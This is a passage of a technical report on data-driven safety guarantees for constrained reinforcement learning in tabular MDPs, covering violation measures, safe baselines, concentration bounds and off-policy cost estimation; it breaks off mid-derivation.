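# Data-driven safety guarantees for constrained reinforcement learning in tabular Markov decision processes

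## The constrained decision problem and what a safety guarantee says

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. After each action, the agent observes the result and receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts it learns to earn more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a numerical cost and sets a limit on it. The cost might count a robot's collisions, the charge it draws from a battery, or the hours a patient spends outside a healthy range. The standard model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), and the reference monograph on it is by Eitan Altman (1999).

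If the agent knew in advance what every action costs and where it leads, it could compute how to stay within the limit. Usually it has to learn this by acting, and an exploratory action may itself break the limit. Data-driven safety guarantees are promises about the cost of the next policy, or of every policy the agent will run, based on the observations collected so far. This report covers the tabular setting, where there are few enough states and actions for a computer to keep a separate count for each state-action pair.

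### The model and a small example

In a finite-horizon CMDP, the agent learns over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. Every episode starts from a state drawn from a fixed distribution $\mu$. At step $h$, the agent is in one of $S$ states, $s$, and picks one of $A$ actions, $a$. It earns a reward $r_h(s,a)$ and incurs a cost $c_h(s,a)$, both between 0 and 1, and the environment moves to state $s'$ with probability $P_h(s'\mid s,a)$. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), the agent knows $\mu$ and the limit on cost but not $P$, $r$ or $c$, and the rewards and costs it observes are noisy.

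A policy $\pi$ is a rule for acting: $\pi_h(a\mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. Its expected reward and expected cost over an episode are

$$V_r^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h,a_h)\Big],\qquad V_c^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c_h(s_h,a_h)\Big],$$

and the problem is to maximise $V_r^{\pi}$ subject to $V_c^{\pi}\le\tau$. The number $\tau$ is the budget. It lies between 0 and $H$, since no episode can cost more than $H$ and a larger budget would rule nothing out.

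The problem is feasible if at least one policy meets the budget. A policy is strictly safe if its expected cost is below the budget, and the difference $\tau-V_c^{\pi}$ is its safety margin. The largest safety margin of any policy is the Slater constant $\zeta$. It is named after Slater's condition in optimisation theory, which holds for a CMDP exactly when a strictly safe policy exists.

In an invented example, a delivery robot takes two steps per episode. At a junction it chooses the fast route, for a reward of 1, or the slow route, for a reward of 0.4. The fast route leads to a crowded aisle with probability 0.5 and the slow route with probability 0.1; otherwise the aisle is clear. On the second step the robot drives through the aisle. If the aisle is crowded, it collides and incurs a cost of 1; if the aisle is clear, the cost is 0. Always going fast therefore has an expected cost of 0.5,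 and always going slow has an expected cost of 0.1. With a budget of 0.2, the slow policy is strictly safe with a margin of 0.1. No policy has a lower expected cost, so $\zeta$ is also 0.1.

A robot that must always take the same route takes the slow one and earns 0.4. It can earn more by choosing its route at random. If it takes the fast route with probability $p$, its expected cost is $0.1+0.4p$, which stays within budget up to $p=1/4$, where it earns 0.55 on average. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) stress in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* that constrained problems like this one may have no optimal deterministic policy.

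The same feature prevents the usual way of solving decision problems from working. Without a budget, a planner can work backwards from the last step and pick the best action in each state separately. A budget links these choices, because whether it allows a risky action in one state depends on how much of it the policy uses in all the others.

### Planning as a linear program

Planners get round this by changing the unknown. Instead of searching over policies they search over occupancy measures. The occupancy measure of a policy is the table of numbers

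$$q_h^{\pi}(s,a)=\Pr(s_h=s,\;a_h=a),$$

the probability that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. Expected cost is a plain weighted sum of these numbers, $V_c^{\pi}=\sum_{h,s,a}q_h^{\pi}(s,a)\,c_h(s,a)$, and the same holds for reward. In the robot's case only one entry carries a cost, the crowded aisle at step two, and its value is $0.1+0.4p$.

A table of numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when it is non-negative and probability flows through it correctly: what enters a state at one step must equal what leaves it through the actions. Those conditions are linear, so the whole planning problem is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves reliably:

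$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{q}\quad & \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,r_h(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,c_h(s,a)\le\tau,\\
& \sum_a q_1(s,a)=\mu(s)\quad\text{for every } s,\\
& \sum_a q_h(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}P_{h-1}(s\mid s',a')\,q_{h-1}(s',a')\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } h\ge 2,\\
& q_h(s,a)\ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

There are $HSA$ variables, so ten states, four actions and ten steps give 400. The solution gives the policy $\pi_h(a\mid s)=q_h(s,a)/\sum_{b}q_h(s,b)$. If the denominator is zero, the policy never reaches state $s$ at step $h$, and any action will do. Some optimal solution is at a corner of the feasible region. Counting the constraints shows that, with a single budget, a corner has at most one more non-zero entry than there are reachable pairs of state and step. So some optimal policy randomises in at most one state at one step, between two actions, as the robot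 does at the junction.

Because the flow conditions are linear, a weighted average of two occupancy measures is also an occupancy measure. If the average gives weight $w$ to the occupancy measure of a policy with cost $C_1$ and weight $1-w$ to that of a policy with cost $C_2$, the policy recovered from it has cost exactly $wC_1+(1-w)C_2$. On average, this policy behaves like an agent that picks one of the two policies at the start of the episode, with probabilities $w$ and $1-w$, and follows it to the end.

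Averaging two policies' action probabilities differs from mixing their occupancy measures, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a cost of 1 arises only if the agent enters a room and then speeds inside it. The first policy enters and speeds, so its expected cost is 1. The second stays out, but would crawl if it were inside, so its expected cost is 0. An equal mixture of their occupancy measures has an expected cost of 1/2. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that enters with probability 1/2 and, once inside, speeds with probability 1/2, so its expected cost is 1/4. The averaged policy is safer than the mixture here, but it would be less safe under some other cost functions.

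Linear mixing also puts a number on what a safety margin is worth. If a known policy costs $c_b<\tau$ and an adventurous one costs $C>\tau$, the largest weight the adventurous one can have without breaking the budget is

$$w=\frac{\tau-c_b}{C-c_b}.$$

For the robot this gives $0.1/0.4=1/4$, as before. As $c_b$ approaches $\tau$, the weight goes to zero, and a policy that uses the whole budget leaves none for trying that alternative. This helps explain why researchers often require strict safety rather than just feasibility.

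The program needs $P$, $r$ and $c$ as inputs, but a learner has only estimates of them. Much of designing a safe algorithm is choosing what to use in place of the true values.

### What "safe" can mean

So far "safe" has meant an expected cost of at most $\tau$, which can be a weak requirement. At $p=1/4$ the robot meets its budget exactly, yet it collides in one episode out of five, each time at five times the budget. This may be acceptable for battery charge or a spending cap, since overspending on one day and underspending on another even out. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) argues that it does not suit planetary exploration, where one violation can end the mission. The paper compares stricter requirements. One is that the total cost of an episode stays below a limit with probability 1. Another limits the expected number of visits to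 a set of unsafe states. A third is that the cost at every step stays below a limit with probability 1. The paper proves that all of these can be rewritten as a limit on each step's cost that changes over time, and it places the ordinary expected-cost CMDP outside that family, as a milder notion.

The terminology is not settled. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "cumulative" from "stepwise" safety, but both constrain expectations, and the stepwise constraint applies to a single step. All of the robot's cost falls on step two, so its one-in-five collision rate would satisfy either a stepwise or a cumulative limit of 0.2. Readers should therefore check whether a claim of stepwise safety constrains only an expectation.

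Safety guarantees also differ in which policies they cover. Many algorithms return a policy at the end of training, and a guarantee about that policy doesn't limit constraint violations during training. This is enough if training happens in a simulator, but a physical robot can have real collisions while it learns. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives separate bounds for the two kinds of policy, though for continuous states rather than the tabular setting. Its best bound on accumulated violation over $K$ episodes grows as $\sqrt{K}$ for the policies the algorithm returns and as $K^{3/4}$ for the policies it executes, because the executed policies include deliberate exploratory actions. At 10,000 episodes, leaving out all other factors, these rates give 100 and 1,000 (own arithmetic).

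Then there is the matter of how to add up violations across episodes. Let $\pi_k$ be the policy that the learner runs in episode $k$. The soft violation is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_c^{\pi_k}-\tau\big),$$

and the hard violation is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\{0,\;V_c^{\pi_k}-\tau\}.$$

Some papers replace the soft sum with zero when it is negative, which doesn't affect what follows. Zhou and colleagues require a utility of at least $b$ instead of limiting cost. Their utilities lie between 0 and 1, so if we define cost as one minus utility, the constraint becomes a budget of $1-b$ and their definitions match the two above.

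Suppose the budget is 3 and the learner alternates between a policy with cost 4 and a policy with cost 2. Each pair of episodes adds $+1$ and $-1$ to the soft violation, and $+1$ and $0$ to the hard violation. After 1,000 episodes, the soft violation is zero, but the hard violation is 500, and 500 of the episodes ran an unsafe policy. Zhou and colleagues state that the soft violation can be zero even when the hard violation grows in proportion to the number of episodes. An upper bound on the hard violation, however, also bounds the soft violation, because the hard violation is never smaller than the soft one.

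A popular family of methods replaces the budget with a penalty on cost, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier that the algorithm raises when cost exceeds the budget and lowers when cost falls below it. The cost can then swing back and forth across the budget, and *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that observed this oscillation in practice. Efroni and colleagues analysed four algorithms for the tabular problem. They bounded the hard violation for the two that solve a linear program in each episode. For the two that adjust a multiplier, they could bound only the signed sum, in which episodes under budget offset episodes over it, and they left open whether a stronger bound holds.

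Only a hard violation of zero means that every episode ran a safe policy. A small violation can still include many unsafe episodes. If it grows as $\sqrt{K}$, for example, it is about 100 after 10,000 episodes. That total could come from 100 episodes that each exceed the budget by one unit, or from 10,000 episodes that each exceed it by 0.01.

| Claim | What has to hold | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
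| Safe returned policy | The final policy costs at most $\tau$ | Any cost during training |
| Soft violation of order $\sqrt{K}$ | The signed sum grows no faster than $\sqrt{K}$ | Half of the episodes unsafe, with cheap episodes offsetting them |
| Bounded soft violation | The signed sum stays below a constant for every $K$ | The same offsetting |
| Hard violation of order $\sqrt{K}$ | The sum of excesses grows no faster than $\sqrt{K}$ | Unsafe episodes throughout, with a shrinking average excess |
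| Zero violation | $V_c^{\pi_k}\le\tau$ in every episode | Single episodes whose actual cost exceeds $\tau$ |

Liu and colleagues treat zero and bounded violation as two cases of one safe-learning problem. The zero case applies when the learner knows a strictly safe policy, and the bounded case when it only knows that one exists. The bounded guarantee is more than slightly weaker, because their definition adds up signed violations across episodes before replacing a negative total with zero. It is therefore a soft notion of safety, and episodes below the constraint limit can offset episodes above it.

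### What the probability covers

No finite amount of noisy data can make a promise certain, so guarantees come with a failure probability $\delta$. Liu and colleagues write the zero-violation guarantee as

$$\Pr\big(V_c^{\pi_k}\le\tau\ \text{ for all } k=1,\dots,K\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

The value $V_c^{\pi_k}$ inside the brackets is already an average over everything that might happen in an episode under $\pi_k$, and the environment is fixed, though unknown. The remaining randomness is in the policy, because the algorithm computed it from earlier episodes, which depended on random transitions, noisy cost readings and the agent's own randomization. If the complete training run of $K$ episodes were repeated many times in identical copies of the environment, no episode would run a policy over budget in at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the repetitions. The theorem does not limit how many episodes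 run a policy over budget in the other repetitions.

The robot's one-in-five chance of a collision is therefore separate from $\delta$. The collision chance comes from the policy and would remain even if the learner knew the MDP perfectly. Lowering $\delta$, which accounts for error from limited data, makes the learner less likely to misjudge a policy's average cost, but it does not make collisions rarer under a policy whose average cost exactly equals the budget.

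The words "for all $k$" make the guarantee much stronger than one that holds for each episode separately with probability 0.95. Under the separate guarantee, if failures were independent, the chance of getting through 100 episodes without one would be $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6% (own arithmetic). Episodes share data, so real failures cluster and the true chance would probably be higher, but we can't work out how much higher from the separate guarantee alone.

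A joint guarantee over all $K$ episodes needs only a modestly larger allowance for sampling error than a guarantee for one episode. A crude way to obtain it is to allow each episode a failure probability of $\delta/K$, so that the number of episodes appears only inside a logarithm. Liu and colleagues raise each estimated cost by an allowance proportional to $\sqrt{\log(16S^2AHK/\delta)}$. With ten states, four actions, ten steps and $\delta=0.05$, going from one episode to a thousand increases that allowance by about 22% (own arithmetic).

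The guarantee also holds only under its assumptions, and $\delta$ does not account for the chance that they are wrong. If the environment changes between episodes, or a number assumed to be known is wrong, the actual failure rate can be anything.

### Where the first safe behaviour comes from

The learner must choose a policy for the first episode before it has any data. Without prior knowledge, any policy might have a cost as high as $H$, so no algorithm can guarantee that the first one is safe. Every guarantee of zero violations during training therefore requires the designer to supply some prior knowledge, which in most of the literature is either a set of safe states or a safe policy.

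The safe-set approach came out of work with Gaussian processes, statistical models that predict an unknown function at unvisited points and attach an uncertainty to each prediction. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, require safety at every step: the agent may enter only states whose safety score is above a threshold. Expressed as a cost, each state $s$ has an unknown cost $c(s)$ that must not exceed a limit $\kappa$. The designer supplies a small set of states known to satisfy this, and a number $L$ that bounds how fast the cost can change with distance. If measurements give an upper bound $u(s')$ on the cost of some state in the safe set, then any state $s$ with

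$$u(s')+L\,d(s,s')\le\kappa$$

is safe as well, where $d$ is the distance between the two. With an upper bound of 0.3, a limit of 0.5 and a cost that changes by at most 0.1 per metre, one such state vouches for everything within two metres.

A state joins the region only if it is safe and the agent can reach it from the current region and return by a safe path. Without a safe way back, the agent could get stuck in a safe state. Among the states that meet these conditions, the algorithm finds those whose measurement might enlarge the region, travels to the one it is most uncertain about, measures it, and repeats. By the theorem, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never visits an unsafe state, and after finitely many measurements the region contains every state the agent could safely have reached, up to a chosen accuracy.

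The algorithm was tested on a simulated rover with a slope limit, using a real 120 by 70 metre elevation map of Mars. It explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move. A version that did not check whether the rover could get back soon got stuck, and one that ignored the slope limit crossed the rim of a crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move.

For these runs, however, Turchetta and colleagues did not use the error allowance that their theorem requires, so the experiment supports the idea of the method more than it tests the guarantee. They fixed the allowance's scaling factor at 2. They said they wanted safety at each iteration instead of jointly over all iterations, because the joint version makes the agent very conservative. The theorem's formula gives a much larger factor. At the first measurement with $\delta=0.05$, it is at least 8,000 for each unit of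 a quantity that measures how much the data can reveal (own arithmetic).

Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, added reward to the problem. Their agent first expands the safe region and then maximises reward inside it. Once the region is fixed, the second stage no longer has to account for uncertainty about safety. Expanding the region to its limit can waste a lot of time, so they add a stopping test. The agent plans as if every uncertain state outside the region had the highest plausible reward and every state inside it had the lowest. If the resulting plan still stays inside the region, the agent stops expanding it. They prove that the agent stays safe at every time step with high probability and earns near-optimal reward on all but a bounded number of steps.

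These assumptions give the learner much more than a safe starting point. Wachi and Sui explain why both parts of the assumption are needed. Without known safe states, the agent has no admissible first move, and without regularity in the safety function, it can infer nothing about states it has not visited. A plain tabular CMDP has no distance between states, so visiting one state, however often, reveals nothing about another. Both papers also assume that the agent knows exactly where each action leads, which is reasonable for a slow rover on a map but much less so when the dynamics are the main thing the learner doesn't know. The initial safe set can be a single state where the agent can stay put, such as the landing site, but someone still has to choose $L$ and the model of smoothness, and an $L$ that is too small makes the region the agent treats as safe too large.

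The other starting point is a known safe policy, which doesn't require distances or deterministic dynamics. The designer supplies a baseline policy and its expected cost $c_b<\tau$. The learner can run this policy in the first episode, fall back on it later, and learn from the episodes it generates. By the mixing argument above, the safety margin $\tau-c_b$ determines how much the learner can try other policies. For autonomous driving, Li and colleagues suggest a conservative rule-based controller that puts collision avoidance first and enforces strict speed limits. In a factory, the baseline could be a control program already in use. Li and colleagues also state that the existence of a strictly safe policy does not by itself make learning safe, because the learner has to know which policy it is.

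The two assumptions are not interchangeable. If the dynamics are known, a set of safe states in which the agent can remain gives a safe policy, which is to stay there. But a safe policy does not give such a set, because a policy with a low average cost can still occasionally visit very bad states. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues instead use an emergency stop that returns the agent to its initial state from anywhere. They note that this often requires human intervention, which can be expensive or unavailable in hazardous places.

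The safe-policy approach requires several inputs, and the baseline's expected cost per episode, $c_b$, seems the hardest to provide. An engineer may be confident that a controller is cautious without knowing whether its expected cost is 0.1 or 0.15. With a budget of 0.2, that is the difference between a margin of 0.1 and one of 0.05. But if the controller has been running for a year, the states, actions and costs recorded in its episodes can be used to estimate $c_b$ directly. The same data also give information about policies that have never been run, at least where those policies take actions that the controller sometimes took. How much of what these methods assume, including the baseline's cost and perhaps the safe policy itself, can be obtained from such data?

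## From logged episodes to an upper bound on cost

The average cost of the controller's logged episodes estimates its expected cost, but may fall below it by chance. A safety argument therefore needs an upper bound, computed from the log, that is at least as large as the true expected cost with probability $1-\delta$ or more. If this bound is within the budget, the operator has a certificate for the controller.

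### Episodes from the policy itself

Suppose an episode costs 1 if a hazard occurs and 0 otherwise, as with the delivery robot's collisions. The budget is 0.05, the failure probability $\delta$ is also 0.05, and a hazard occurred in 2% of the logged episodes. Whether this is enough evidence that the expected cost is within budget depends on the number of episodes.

The simplest tool is Hoeffding's inequality. Let $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$ be the costs of $n$ independent episodes of the same policy, each between 0 and 1, and let $\bar Z$ be their average. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

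$$\mathbb{E}[Z]\le \bar Z+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The observed rate is 0.03 below the budget, and the square root shrinks to 0.03 after 1,665 runs (own arithmetic).

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, criticise this allowance for ignoring how noisy the costs are. A hazard that occurs half the time has a variance of 0.25, and one that occurs 2% of the time has a variance of 0.0196, so the average is much steadier in the second case. Bennett's inequality takes advantage of this by replacing Hoeffding's allowance with

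$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Z)\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{3n}.$$

With a variance of 0.0196, 192 runs would be enough (own arithmetic). But an operator who doesn't know the hazard rate doesn't know the variance either. Maurer and Pontil therefore prove a version that uses the sample variance $V_n$, at the price of larger constants. This is the empirical Bernstein bound:

$$\mathbb{E}[Z]\le \bar Z+\sqrt{\frac{2\,\ell\,V_n}{n}}+\frac{7\,\ell}{3(n-1)},\qquad \ell=\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

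Twelve hazards in 600 runs give an upper bound of 0.0499, just inside the budget. Nearly half of the allowance comes from the last term, which protects against a sample that varies little only by chance. That term shrinks as $1/n$, so it matters most when there are few runs.

When costs can only be 0 or 1, the operator does not need inequalities, because the number of hazards in $n$ runs follows a binomial distribution. If the true hazard rate were 0.05, the probability of seeing four or fewer hazards in 200 runs would be 0.026, and it would be smaller for any higher rate. Since 0.026 is below $\delta$, the operator can certify a policy with this result. Three hazards in 150 runs give the same observed rate, but the corresponding probability is 0.055, which is above $\delta$, so the operator cannot certify the policy.

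| Bound | Costs it covers | Runs needed at an observed rate of 2% | Runs needed if no hazard occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Anything from 0 to 1 | 1,665 | 600 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Anything from 0 to 1 | About 600 | 174 |
| Exact binomial | Only 0 or 1 | About 200 | 59 |

The run counts and the calculations in this paragraph are this report's own. The run counts describe the data a certificate requires, which isn't the same as how many runs to plan. A policy with a true hazard rate of 0.02 has four or fewer hazards in 200 runs only 63% of the time, so an operator who stops at 200 will often fail to certify a safe policy. Even a certified policy may have only a small safety margin that the operator can count on. Four hazards in 200 runs give an exact upper bound of about 0.045, which leaves a margin of about 0.005, although the observed margin is 0.03. Methods that take $c_b$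 as an input would have to use the smaller margin.

For costs that accumulate over an episode, the total lies between 0 and $H$. Dividing by $H$ brings it back to the range from 0 to 1, but the allowance grows by a factor of $H$ when the operator converts back. Under Hoeffding's inequality, keeping the same gap therefore takes $H^2$ times as many runs. With $H=10$, a gap of 0.03 takes about 166,000 runs instead of 1,665 (own arithmetic). The empirical Bernstein bound is affected less if high-cost episodes are rare, because its main term depends on how much the costs vary and only its last term grows with $H$.

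### Checking more than once

These bounds assume that the operator chose the number of runs in advance. Repeating the test after every run and stopping at the first pass can push the probability of a wrong pass above $\delta$. Consider a policy whose true hazard rate is very slightly above 0.05, so that every pass is a mistake. Under the exact binomial test, it can first pass at run 59, if no hazard has occurred, which has probability 0.048. Otherwise, it can pass at run 93 with one hazard, at run 124 with two, at run 153 with three and at run 181 with four. The probability that it has passed at some point by run 200 is 0.117, more than twice the stated $\delta$ (own arithmetic). *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem in online experiments, where companies watch results continuously using intervals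 designed for a fixed sample.

One remedy is the union bound, under which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If an operator schedules ten checks and runs each with a failure probability of 0.005, the chance of a wrong pass at any of them is at most 0.05. The stricter test needs modestly more runs. At an observed rate of 2%, it passes with seven hazards in 350 runs instead of four in 200 (own arithmetic).

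The same correction applies when the operator tests several policies and keeps the one that looks safest. Maurer and Pontil state it for any finite class, replacing $\delta$ with $\delta/M$ in every bound when there are $M$ candidates. Testing 100 candidates instead of one raises the number of runs Hoeffding's inequality requires per policy from 1,665 to 4,223 (own arithmetic).

If the operator wants to check at any time without a schedule, the bound has to hold at all times together. Howard and colleagues give one in closed form. For costs between 0 and 1 their allowance is half of the one they state for noisier data, and

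$$\Pr\left(\mathbb{E}[Z]\le \bar Z_t+0.85\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(2t)+0.72\ln(10.4/\delta)}{t}}\ \text{ for all } t\ge 1\right)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\bar Z_t$ is the average of the first $t$ costs. A sequence of bounds or intervals with this property is a confidence sequence. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) identifies the position of "for all $t$", inside the probability, as the key difference from an ordinary interval. Howard and colleagues prove that the property is equivalent to validity at any stopping time, even one that depends on the data.

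In the example, this formula requires about 4,900 runs, roughly three times as many as Hoeffding's inequality (own arithmetic). Howard and colleagues don't recommend it unless a simple formula is vital. In one illustration, a version they compute numerically is at most twice as wide as an ordinary large-sample interval across sample sizes spanning five orders of magnitude. Asymptotic confidence sequences also extend the normal approximation to repeated checks, but they don't guarantee the stated $\delta$ at any particular sample size.

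### Episodes from a different policy

Now suppose that the log comes from the controller, with action probabilities $\pi^b_h(a\mid s)$, and the operator wants to bound the cost of a new policy $\pi$ that has never run. Importance sampling reweights each logged episode by how much more likely the new policy would have been to produce it. That ratio is easy to compute. The probability of an episode is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities, and the unknown transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel:

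$$\hat V_c^{\pi}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i\,C_i,\qquad \rho_i=\prod_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\pi_h(a_h^i\mid s_h^i)}{\pi_h^b(a_h^i\mid s_h^i)},$$

where $C_i$ is the total cost of episode $i$. The estimate is unbiased as long as the controller sometimes takes every action that the new policy might take. The operator doesn't need a model of the environment, and the states don't even have to be finite in number.

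Because each weight is a product over the steps of an episode, the weights can vary widely. Suppose the controller chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of ten steps, and the new policy always takes the first. An episode then has weight $2^{10}=1{,}024$ if the controller took the first action all ten times, and zero otherwise. In 1,000 logged episodes there is about a 38% chance that none matches the new policy (own arithmetic). If none matches, the estimated cost is zero, however dangerous the new policy is. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) reviews this "curse of horizon", in which the variance of the weights can grow exponentially with $H$, even in very simple tabular problems.

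This makes the bounds of the previous sections hard to use. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) applies the empirical Bernstein bound to importance-weighted data, with an extra factor $b$ for the largest value the estimate can take. An episode in a contextual bandit has a single step, so $b$ involves only one ratio. In the ten-step example, $b$ involves a product of ten ratios, which can reach 1,024. The last term of the bound alone then takes about 294,000 episodes to fall to 0.03 (own arithmetic).

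*Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) notes that weighted returns often have heavy upper tails. The sample average is therefore usually too low, which is cautious when estimating reward but dangerous when estimating cost. The operator can avoid underestimating cost by defining utility as $H$ minus cost, finding a lower bound on the new policy's expected utility, and subtracting that bound from $H$. If no episode matches, the utility estimate is zero and the cost estimate is $H$, which is appropriate when the data contain nothing relevant. The operator can also cap the largest weighted utilities, because capping can only lower their mean, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also a lower bound on the original mean.

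Several variants reduce the variance. The stepwise version weights the cost at step $h$ by only the first $h$ ratios, since later actions cannot affect it. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that this introduces a bias but can lower the variance considerably. Because of the bias, inequalities for averages of independent terms no longer apply directly. Doubly robust estimators combine the weights with a learned model. In a Mountain Car experiment, *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) found that plain importance sampling could not accept policies very different from the one that collected the data, and that the doubly robust method gained more value with similar safety on the larger dataset. In Yin and colleagues' comparison, though, the squared error of doubly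 robust methods is still exponential in $H$ in general.

Practitioners often use approximate bounds. A common choice is Student's t-test, which treats the average as normally distributed. Because this assumption may be false, *Diverse Exploration* reports that policies passing the test are called "semi-safe". *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) compared its method with importance-sampling methods, but set their $\delta$ to 0.9 and 1, which correspond to confidence levels of 10% and zero. The benchmark is therefore little evidence of how these methods perform when they have to give a real guarantee.

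### Estimating a model from counts

With finitely many states and actions, the operator can estimate the environment instead of reweighting episodes. Let $N_h(s,a)$ be the number of times the log contains action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, and $N_h(s,a,s')$ the number of times the next state was $s'$. The estimated transition probability is

$$\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{N_h(s,a,s')}{N_h(s,a)},$$

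and the estimated cost $\hat c_h(s,a)$ is the average of the costs observed there. The operator then works backwards from the last step to compute what the new policy would cost in the estimated environment.

In the ten-step example, about half of the 1,000 episodes contain the first action at any given step. All of these episodes help estimate the action's effect, whether or not their other steps match the new policy. The model can combine a first step from one episode with a second step from another because the next state depends only on the current state, action and step.

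Yin and colleagues show that, for large $n$, the squared error of the count-based estimate is of order $H^2\tau_s\tau_a/n$, against $\exp(H)/n$ for importance sampling. Here $\tau_s$ is the largest ratio between the probabilities with which the new policy and the controller visit any state, and $\tau_a$ is the largest ratio between their action probabilities. The count-based estimate also attains the lower bound on variance for this problem. However, $\tau_s$ can itself grow exponentially with $H$. If the state records every action so far, the new policy reaches the last state of the example with certainty and the controller reaches it with probability $1/2^9$, so $\tau_s$ is 512 (own arithmetic) and the count-based estimate loses its advantage.

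These results are about average squared error, so they don't provide a certificate. The standard estimator also sets costs and transition probabilities to zero for state-action pairs that never occur in the log, which makes unexplored actions appear to have zero cost. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) measures the uncertainty in the estimate by fitting many models to resampled data. It reports that this method is much more data-efficient than importance sampling, but the resulting bounds are approximate.

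When the operator can still choose how to collect data, running the new policy may not be the best option. *SaVeR* (Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak, 2024) chooses actions to reduce the variance of the estimate, and returns to a default policy whenever the accumulated safety falls below a set fraction of what the default would have achieved. The paper assumes known transitions and shows that in some environments no safe method can collect such data efficiently.

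### A confidence set for the transitions

To turn the counts into a guarantee, the operator needs bounds on how wrong the model can be. Each visit to a state-action pair is a trial that either leads to $s'$ or does not, so the bounds for hazard rates apply to every transition probability. Yu and colleagues apply the empirical Bernstein bound and obtain

$$|P_h(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)|\le \epsilon_h(s'\mid s,a)=2\sqrt{\frac{\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,L}{N_h(s,a)-1}}+\frac{14L}{3(N_h(s,a)-1)},$$

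with $L=\ln(HSAK/\delta)$. For pairs with fewer than two visits they replace $N_h(s,a)-1$ by 1, which makes the radius larger than 1 and allows any probability. The confidence set consists of all transition models that satisfy these inequalities.

The logarithm comes from a union bound over the $S^2AH$ combinations of state, action, next state and step, and over the number of visits. The number of visits is random because the agent's earlier observations influence where it goes, so the inequality must hold for every count that could arise. Each episode adds at most one visit at a given step, so there are $K$ such counts. With ten states, four actions, ten steps and 1,000 episodes, the union bound covers four million statements. Dividing $\delta$ by four million widens the main term of a bound by a factor of only about 2.5 (own arithmetic).

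The allowance has to match the inequality that justifies it. *Learning with Safety Constraints* (HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues, 2020) uses the smaller of a Hoeffding radius and an empirical Bernstein radius, which is sensible because either can be tighter. However, the last term of its Bernstein radius is printed with a coefficient of 2/3, where Maurer and Pontil have 7/3. Suppose a transition has probability 0.00554, the log contains 1,000 visits, and the allowed failure probability for this one statement is 0.001. With probability 0.0039, the log contains no such transition, and the printed interval then ends at 0.00553, just below the true value (own arithmetic). The failure rate is almost four times what it should be. A larger constant fixes this without changing how the error depends on $S$, $H$ or the amount of data.

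Yu and colleagues' transition set fails with probability up to $4\delta$, and the probability that any of the events in their analysis fails is at most $14\delta$. For an overall failure probability of 0.05, a user has to run the method with $\delta=0.05/14$, which widens the main terms by about 8% in the same ten-state example (own arithmetic).

### From transition error to cost

The next step is to find out how much an error in the transition probabilities can change a policy's cost. Let $\tilde P$ be any model in the confidence set, and write $V_c^{\pi}(P)$ and $V_c^{\pi}(\tilde P)$ for the expected cost of $\pi$ in the true environment and in the model. Let $V_{h}(s)$ be the true expected cost from step $h$ to the end of the episode, starting in $s$. The value difference lemma states that

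$$V_c^{\pi}(P)-V_c^{\pi}(\tilde P)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\tilde P}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\sum_{s'}\big(P_h-\tilde P_h\big)(s'\mid s_h,a_h)\,V_{h+1}(s')\right].$$

The derivation uses an episode that follows the model for its first $h$ transitions and the true environment after that. With $h=0$ it runs entirely in the true environment, and with $h=H-1$ entirely in the model. The episodes for $h-1$ and $h$ differ only in the $h$-th transition. Both reach $(s_h,a_h)$ through the model, and both have the true expected cost $V_{h+1}$ from step $h+1$ onwards. The difference in their expected costs therefore comes only from the next-state probabilities, which gives the inner sum. Summing these differences over all $h$ gives the lemma.

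The lemma is useful because the expectation is taken in the model, where the operator can compute it. The true values $V_{h+1}$ are unknown but cannot exceed $H$, and two models in the confidence set differ by at most $2\epsilon_h$ in each probability. An error at step $h$ therefore changes the cost by at most

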